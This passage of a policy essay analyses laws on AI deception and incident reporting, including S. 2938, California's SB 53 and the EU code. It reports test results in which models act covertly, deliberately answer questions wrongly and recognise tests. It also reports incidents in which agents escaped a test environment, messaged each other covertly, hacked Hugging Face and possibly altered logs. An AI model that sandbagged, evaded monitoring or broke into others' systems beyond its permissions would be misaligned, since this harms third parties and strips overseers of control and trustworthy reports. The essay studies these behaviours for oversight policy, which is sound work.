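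A company in that position could charge for medical answers or make them more accurate instead of refusing. A negligence rule would also protect a company that had taken reasonable care. But the example shows that strict liability works best when a company captures most of the value of its product. This is a reason to confine A5607's approach to severe harms or paid services, and to be careful with multipliers, which would give companies even more reason to refuse if courts set them too high.

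Defending even a meritless claim can cost smaller developers more than they earn. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also cannot monitor users or withdraw a faulty version, and someone else may have removed the safeguards. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This puts the responsibility on a business that can test the final product. A general exemption for small companies would be riskier, since a company with few assets already has the least to lose from a catastrophe, and dangerous projects might move to companies that qualified.

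Compulsory insurance could make small companies' promises to pay damages credible. Insurers would also have reason to charge more for risky models and to require tests before offering cover. But insurers use past losses to price risks, and AI has few past losses. They also rely on customers not all suffering losses at once, and a fault in a widely used model could harm millions of people on the same day. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

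Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps the industry's total liability. A similar fund could compensate victims of an AI disaster that would bankrupt any single developer, but a cap would again leave part of the risk with the public. Premiums would have to reflect how dangerous each developer's models are, or careful companies would subsidise reckless ones.

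## Mandatory testing for deception before release

Mandatory testing aims to find a deceptive model while its developer can still withhold it from release. A lawsuit, by contrast, comes after the harm, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left who can pay damages. Testing matters most for scheming, because a model that misleads only its developer may give users nothing to complain about.

Park and colleagues propose classing AI systems capable of deception as high-risk by default. Developers would have to test these systems regularly for deceptive behaviour, during development and after release, and send technical documentation to regulators before release. They would also have to log each system's outputs, monitor them for deception and keep backup systems that could correct it. They would have to postpone release until reliable safety tests had proved the system trustworthy, then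 release it gradually so that they could fix problems as they emerged. The rules would also cover game-playing programs such as CICERO, because the research behind them could be used in other products.

Any capable language model can write a convincing lie on request, so nearly all language models would be high-risk by default. The rule also demands proof that a model is trustworthy, which no existing test can provide, so applying it strictly would stop every release.

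### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September of that year. It would require developers to submit to testing but not to achieve any particular result.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would pass that mark in about a month. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, and already requires the developers of such models to evaluate them.

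A computing threshold is easy to check, but it does not measure deception. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warn that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a fixed threshold may miss models that regulators care about. Under S. 2938 the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

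The bill defines scheming behaviour as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A chatbot that tells a user the wrong dose of paracetamol would not meet this definition. The bill does not define "operators", so it is unclear whether the word includes a customer who receives a false report from a coding agent they are using.

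The bill would require the government to study the likelihood of several "adverse AI incidents", including scheming and loss of control. It defines loss of control so broadly that the term includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions or programming. That would cover GPT-5.6 Sol's uploads of sensitive data to unapproved services and, arguably, many ordinary bugs.

The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. It could demand a model's code, its training data, details of how the company trained it, and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. With this access, testers could learn far more than an outsider can by chatting with the model. They could use the weights to study what happens inside the model as it answers, and the training data to check whether it has already seen their questions.

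The bill would bar companies from deploying a covered model unless they took part in the testing programme and handed over what the department asked for, with daily fines for violations. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, which includes publishing the weights. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so the developer could release the model even if the report described scheming. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests and does not specify whether a developer has to wait for the results. Depending on who ran the programme, taking part could be a formality or delay a release for months.

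The bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with evidence, which helps explain why it sets no pass mark. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including standards, certification and licences, and then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The two senators' 2023 framework was stricter. According to Guha and colleagues, it would have created an independent body to license companies that wanted to deploy the most sophisticated models.

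*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the bill as a foundation for stricter rules but objects that it requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that takes steps to start a training run, so the department could perhaps ask questions early. But nothing in the bill would stop a company from using an untested model on its own systems. This is a serious gap for a law concerned with scheming, because a model can deceive its developer without ever reaching a customer.

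Some companies have voluntarily accepted outside scrutiny of their internal use of AI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment by the evaluation group METR of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A milder bill, Representative Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology into how to monitor AI systems for goals of their own. It would not require anyone to test a model.

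### What a deception test measures

In most tests for scheming, researchers put a model in a situation where deceiving someone would help it reach a goal, then count how often it does so. They may also run the same task without the incentive, since a model that misreports its work equally often in both versions is probably just making mistakes. In other tests, researchers ask the same question in several ways and look for contradictory answers. A third method is to examine the model's internal activity for patterns that distinguish statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. Park and colleagues compare this to a lie detector.

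These tests measure a model's propensity to deceive. Testers can also measure its ability to deceive, for instance by telling it to carry out a forbidden task without a monitor noticing. A model that tries and fails is safe for now, even if it is inclined to deceive, but only until a more capable model replaces it.

Counting deceptions in a test also has statistical limits. If a model deceives nobody in *n* independent trials, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 300 clean trials, the model might still deceive someone in 1% of similar situations. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would still deceive people 100 times a day. These figures apply to real use only if the trials resemble the model's real work.

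In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that specialises in tests for scheming, published an early large study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). The study used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments to look for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. In one scenario, OpenAI's model o3 came across a document stating that the company would not release a model that did too well in chemistry, and o3 deliberately answered some questions wrongly.

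Across the evaluations, o3 acted covertly 13% of the time, and the smaller o4-mini 8.7%. The researchers then trained both models to reason about a written set of rules against covert action before doing anything. The rates fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini.

This improvement may not hold outside a test, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. When the researchers varied this, the models acted covertly less often if their reasoning recognised a test than if it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests.

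### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has remained a problem in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for unwanted behaviour and goals. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that other misbehaviour might have been missed too.

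METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. This is a problem for any pre-release testing scheme, because some of the best evidence about a model appears only after release. The same point supports Park and colleagues' idea of releasing models gradually.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Training makes the problem worse if it rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

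A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. So a model that has learned to expect tests may be reckless when the consequences are real. The incidents also show that testing has its own dangers. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, as is standard in such evaluations, and a law requiring more of these tests would create more chances for the same error.

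### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose that 5% of new models conceal something important from their developers. A test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the models that conceal nothing. Now suppose instead that concealing models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them. For 1,000 models the results would be:

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
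| Concealing models flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Concealing models that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Other models wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Other models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model which passed is concealing something | 10 / 865, about 1.2% | 40 / 895, about 4.5% |
| Chance that a flagged model is concealing something | 40 / 135, about 30% | 10 / 105, about 10% |

A regulator would have put the chance of concealment at 5% before the test. A pass on the better test reduces that to about 1.2%, but a pass on the weaker test reduces it only to about 4.5%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it. If the catch rate fell to 10%, the same as the rate of false alarms, a pass would provide no information.

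The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. If half of all models concealed something, a model that passed the better test would still have an 18% chance of doing so.

Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt can fail for different reasons. Passing two independent tests of the better kind would reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. But a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise the next, so regulators would do better to combine scenarios with a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal activity or records of its ordinary work.

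If a law set a pass mark and blocked every model that failed, even the better test would hold back more than two harmless models for each one that was concealing something. The weaker test would hold back nearly ten. At present, then, a failed test is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor reason to ban it automatically, which supports S. 2938's approach. But a developer under commercial pressure can use the same figures as an excuse to dismiss a true alarm.

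### What outside reviewers can establish

In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more plausible. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low.

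They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit than Anthropic did to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A conclusion that rests on limited capability soon goes out of date, because the next model will be more capable.

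With access to Anthropic's internal report, Jurkovic and colleagues could check whether each claim followed from the evidence offered for it and compare the report with the published version. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose. But they worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only a company's report cannot discover problems the company overlooked or find out whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching.

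Outside scrutiny can help before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. Anthropic found the last of its four break-ins in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Reviewers have since gained more access. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto their published risk analysis. More access can lead to sharper disagreement. In November, METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible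 that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, not deception, but a test for deception would depend on the same kind of access.

Cotra thinks it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check standard claims against settled rules, but AI companies don't yet make claims about loss of control in a form that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. On this view, METR's work is more like reviewing a scientific paper than auditing accounts. Its judgements can still be valuable, but a law that treated them as certificates would imply more assurance than the reviewers give.

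### Independence and secrecy

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, Anthropic might have vetoed a harsher review.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close personal ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the comparison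 is weak because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties have not made it unwilling to criticize. The objection about authority is stronger, and only a law can answer it. S. 2938 would partly do so by making it illegal for a company to deploy its model if it denied access to government testers.

A law that relied on private auditors would have to settle who chooses and pays them. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid with government funds than when the audited company paid them. They also describe a civil rights audit publicised by HireVue, which sells AI hiring software. HireVue had apparently limited the audit's scope, and it let people read the audit only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. One remedy would be a body like the one that inspects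 the work of American accounting firms. Research suggests that its inspections have improved audits, though inspectors expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits they examined for 2022.

Even a reviewer with wide access may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate reason, and METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and mattered. But other researchers cannot check a judgement without seeing the evidence for it, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

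The tests under S. 2938 would be classified, so the bill would replace the company's secrecy with the government's. A government has good reason to keep the content of a test secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the results, because a government could publish how often a model deceived its testers, and how confident they were, without revealing the scenarios. Handing over weights would also add a security risk, because thieves would have one more place to steal them from.

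### Delay, cost and the difficulty of licensing

A licence would go further than S. 2938 by forbidding release until a regulator approved the model. Guha and colleagues doubt that governments could make licensing work. Crash tests are useful because engineers know what a car crash looks like, but developers release general-purpose models without knowing everything that people will do with them. A model might therefore behave honestly in every situation the testers thought of and still deceive people in another.

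Updates are a further difficulty, because developers revise their models often and a small change in training can alter how a model behaves. Companies would put off useful repairs if every update needed a new licence, but if no update needed one, the model in use might soon be very different from the one approved. The US Food and Drug Administration has explored a compromise for medical devices that use AI, in which the first approval also covers certain planned changes. But it is hard to see how a developer could plan for a change in a model's tendency to deceive.

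Drug review gives a rough idea of how long testing could delay a release. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it was 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. AI companies often release a new flagship model within a year of the last, so even a ten-month review could end just as the model's successor was ready. Delay also leaves users without better tools, and it can reduce safety if the older model they keep using is more deceptive.

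Testing costs money too, and a fixed cost burdens small companies most. Guha and colleagues fear that licences would entrench the largest developers, who might also lobby for rules that suit them. How serious this is depends on the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the month-long training run described above would cost about $140 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford a few million dollars for tests. But computing power is getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time, including smaller ones. The problem would be much more serious under Park and colleagues' proposal, which has no size threshold.

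Governments would also struggle to find the staff. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work in government. The Department of Energy is better placed than most agencies, since its national laboratories have supercomputers and long experience with classified work. But it has no authority over foreign developers, who may release their models elsewhere if they don't want a licence.

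Standards might make licences more predictable, but they take time. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, then delayed enforcing it twice after receiving many comments and requests to clarify what an audit involved. Bias in hiring is much better understood than scheming. Guha and colleagues mention a more flexible model from cybersecurity, in which auditors check whether a company has set up rigorous internal controls and follows them. Auditors could apply this model to deception now, for example by confirming that a developer ran the tests it had promised and investigated every alarm. But a company could follow weak controls perfectly, so the regulator would need to decide which controls are good enough.

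## Duties to report deceptive models and to describe risks truthfully

California mostly lets AI developers decide which safety controls are good enough. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish the controls they have chosen and to follow them. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to report the most serious incidents to the state. The act addresses scheming directly, since companies may have to report a model that deceives its own developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. He had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, a year before signing it.

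### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. S. 2938, the federal testing bill, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

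The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
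- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Wrong answers about paracetamol fall outside this definition however many people they harm, because bad advice is not on the list.

Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. S. 2938 has no such requirement. The company must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

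The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and listed what legislators had removed to satisfy opponents, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

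In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since the companies have most of the expertise and the state can check their claims. But they also want California to build up the organisations that would do the checking, and until it does, the state will have to take most of those claims on trust.

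### A complaint about missing risk assessments

Outsiders can at least compare a company's published promises with its published results. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this in September 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. There it promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model would receive a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

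OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This may be a fair answer on cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating, but it is a weak one on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for that danger. OpenAI may have done the assessment without publishing it, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary when it releases a model.

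The complaint also shows how strict enforcement without minimum standards could encourage companies to write vague frameworks. As Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out, companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. OpenAI is open to accusation because it made a specific promise that anyone could check. A company that promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to accuse.

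### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

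A company's statements must therefore be reasonable as well as sincere. If a company announced that none of its models could escape its monitoring, and its engineers believed this but had never tested it, the statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. This standard resembles negligence and differs from the FTC's test for deceptive advertising, under which good faith is no defence.

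The ban will probably work best on facts that an investigator can check, such as whether a company ran a test or which of its agents it monitors. It will be hard to apply to forecasts. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but disagreed about the reasons, and a court could easily find both positions reasonable. The ban also does not cover most false claims about a model's honesty. Meta's claims about CICERO, for example, would not break it, because a program that plays Diplomacy poses no catastrophic risk.

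### Who may report a company from inside

Employees may know that a public statement is false long before anyone else does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk, or to punish them for doing so. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter, but the law does not list journalists.

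Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which is a demanding standard that favors the employee.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. Late amendments removed contractors, which matters because the industry relies on outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these changes. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct,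 and a company can take a serious risk with a model without breaking any law.

### The clause on deceptive models

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three kinds of incident count only if harm has already occurred: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

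The fourth kind is deception, and it requires no actual harm. Instead it has several other conditions, all of which must hold.

1. **The model "uses deceptive techniques".** The law does not define these. Lying about an action or falsifying a record would surely count. It is less clear whether a model has used a deceptive technique if it merely acts where nobody is looking.
2. **It uses them "against the frontier developer".** Lies to users don't count, and neither do lies to a business that has built a product on the model.
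3. **Its purpose is to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring".** A coding agent that falsely tells its developer's staff that it has finished a job has deceived them, but usually not in order to escape supervision.
4. **This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, testers gave o3 a reason to fail a chemistry test on purpose, and it did. Without this exception, companies would have to consider a report whenever such a test worked, and might run fewer of them.
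5. **It demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".** The law does not specify what the risk must have increased from. The word "demonstrates" suggests that an incident can count because of what it reveals about a model, even if the incident itself did little damage.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. A model that disables its own monitoring to finish a spreadsheet has done nothing dangerous, but the same ability could be catastrophic in a model that runs a power grid. The developer has to judge how much the harmless incident indicates about the risk of a serious one, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk is low.

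### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May. During training, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant.

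OpenAI then resumed a set of cybersecurity tests, with fewer safeguards than it puts on released models. The tests included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to do this. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

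It is harder to establish how far the agents tried to hide their actions. When the news broke, Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) described the escape as secret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer that uses METR's data, lists "Manipulating Logs" among the agents' activities, which could mean that they were hiding what they had done or faking evidence for the program that graded their test. The explainer adds that METR found no sign that any of about 1,200 agents had tried to warn a human. But staying silent is weaker evidence of deception than lying, and some agents wrote in their reasoning, which a monitor could have read, that the attack was probably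 unauthorised.

### Why the state did not require a report

California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording suggests why. Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion of damage, so the three categories that require harm did not apply and only the deception clause could have.

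OpenAI had a good argument that the agents had not met the first condition, because they got past most of the controls by exploiting software flaws, which does not require deceiving anyone. The argument is much weaker if the agents altered logs to avoid detection. The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it had designed its tests to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not the deception of its own staff.

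It was debatable whether the incident met the condition on catastrophic risk. No one was close to dying, and the agents were trying to get test answers. But they had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a model able to do this to Hugging Face might do it to a hospital. The state's reading is defensible, but a clause written to catch early warnings is of little use if it doesn't cover this one.

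The state would have learned little from a report that it did not soon learn anyway. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and it announced its involvement two days later, well within the 15-day limit. A lower reporting threshold would have mattered more in May, when OpenAI's team first saw agents reaching the internet. If OpenAI had been required to report that within 15 days, the deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the break-in. Writing the report might also have forced someone at OpenAI to work out what the team had seen.

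California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI says it traced the attack itself and then notified Hugging Face. Such a dispute would matter under SB 53, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

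### Recklessness without concealment

Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic examined four break-ins in September and found recklessness but no attempt at concealment.

On those findings, the deception clause does not apply, because a model that breaks into a stranger's computer when it mistakes a real environment for a simulation has not deceived its developer. Anthropic would have had to report the incidents only if they had caused death, injury or a catastrophe.

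There is good reason to treat concealment as worse than recklessness, because a model that hides its actions defeats the monitoring that would reveal the next incident. A reckless model leaves evidence that its developer can find and use to retrain it. But the damage to an organisation whose systems a model has entered can be the same in both cases. The distinction also depends on how the developer interprets its model's behaviour, often from reasoning that no outsider sees. It makes more sense to use the distinction to rank incidents by urgency than to decide whether developers must report them to the state.

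### The amendments OpenAI requested

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wanted developers to be required to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Finally, it asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

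This definition would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the kind of break-in that Anthropic found, because it does not depend on deception. The word "could" might also cover near misses. But the definition protects only third parties. During the same weeks, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters, which alone would not qualify. Nor would a model that deceived its developer for months without touching anyone else's systems, so the amendment would have to add to the existing clause rather than replace it.

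### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has influenced other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws differ most obviously in how quickly developers must report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours but, unlike SB 53, contains no whistleblower protections.

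A 72-hour deadline gets a warning to the state while it may still be useful, but the first report will often be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI, for example, took more than five weeks to publish its full technical account. A short initial notice that the company can correct later seems the best compromise, and SB 53 already allows amended reports. New York's lack of whistleblower rules may be a bigger problem, because a fast deadline does not help if a company decides that an incident does not count and nobody inside can safely object.

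The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, varies the deadline with the harm:

| Serious incident under the EU code | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
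| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code fits the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53 does, because the second row requires neither injury nor deception. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the main model in the attack was for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part, so the European rules might have applied to only a fraction of what happened.

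### Too few reports or too many

Companies have strong reasons to report too little. They decide whether an incident meets the threshold, and an admission may lead to lawsuits. The duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. Even a thorough search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first search did with one of its four break-ins. The problem is worst with deceptive models, since the 15-day reporting period never starts for an incident that the model successfully hides. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would therefore help more than a shorter deadline.

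California has already had trouble getting information from OpenAI by other means. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes how Bonta used a subpoena in the autumn to obtain details of the company's model security. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that the company had also failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. These are allegations, but a clear duty to report such incidents would have left less room for dispute.

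If the reporting threshold is too low, important reports are easy to overlook among trivial ones. OpenAI found objectionable actions in 0.25% of its staff's coding tasks. If developers had to report every such action, an agent performing a million tasks a day would generate 2,500 reports a day at that rate. A cautious company might even prefer to report everything, because nobody could then accuse it of hiding an incident.

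Aviation handles minor incidents separately. Pilots in the United States can send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. California could similarly require immediate reports only for serious incidents, and have large developers add counts and short descriptions of lesser ones to the summaries they already send every three months. Granting a waiver to AI companies would be riskier than granting one to pilots, since a company could train models carelessly and rely on reporting to avoid penalties. The waiver should cover late or mistaken reports, not the conduct that led to the incident.

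### What the public gets to see

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Secrecy is useful because a report on a break-in may describe unfixed flaws, and because companies will write more candidly if competitors and claimants' lawyers cannot read it. But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about a weakness they may share. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack publicly, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own. They might have done so anyway, but a confidential report to an office in Sacramento would have given them no reason to look for break-ins.

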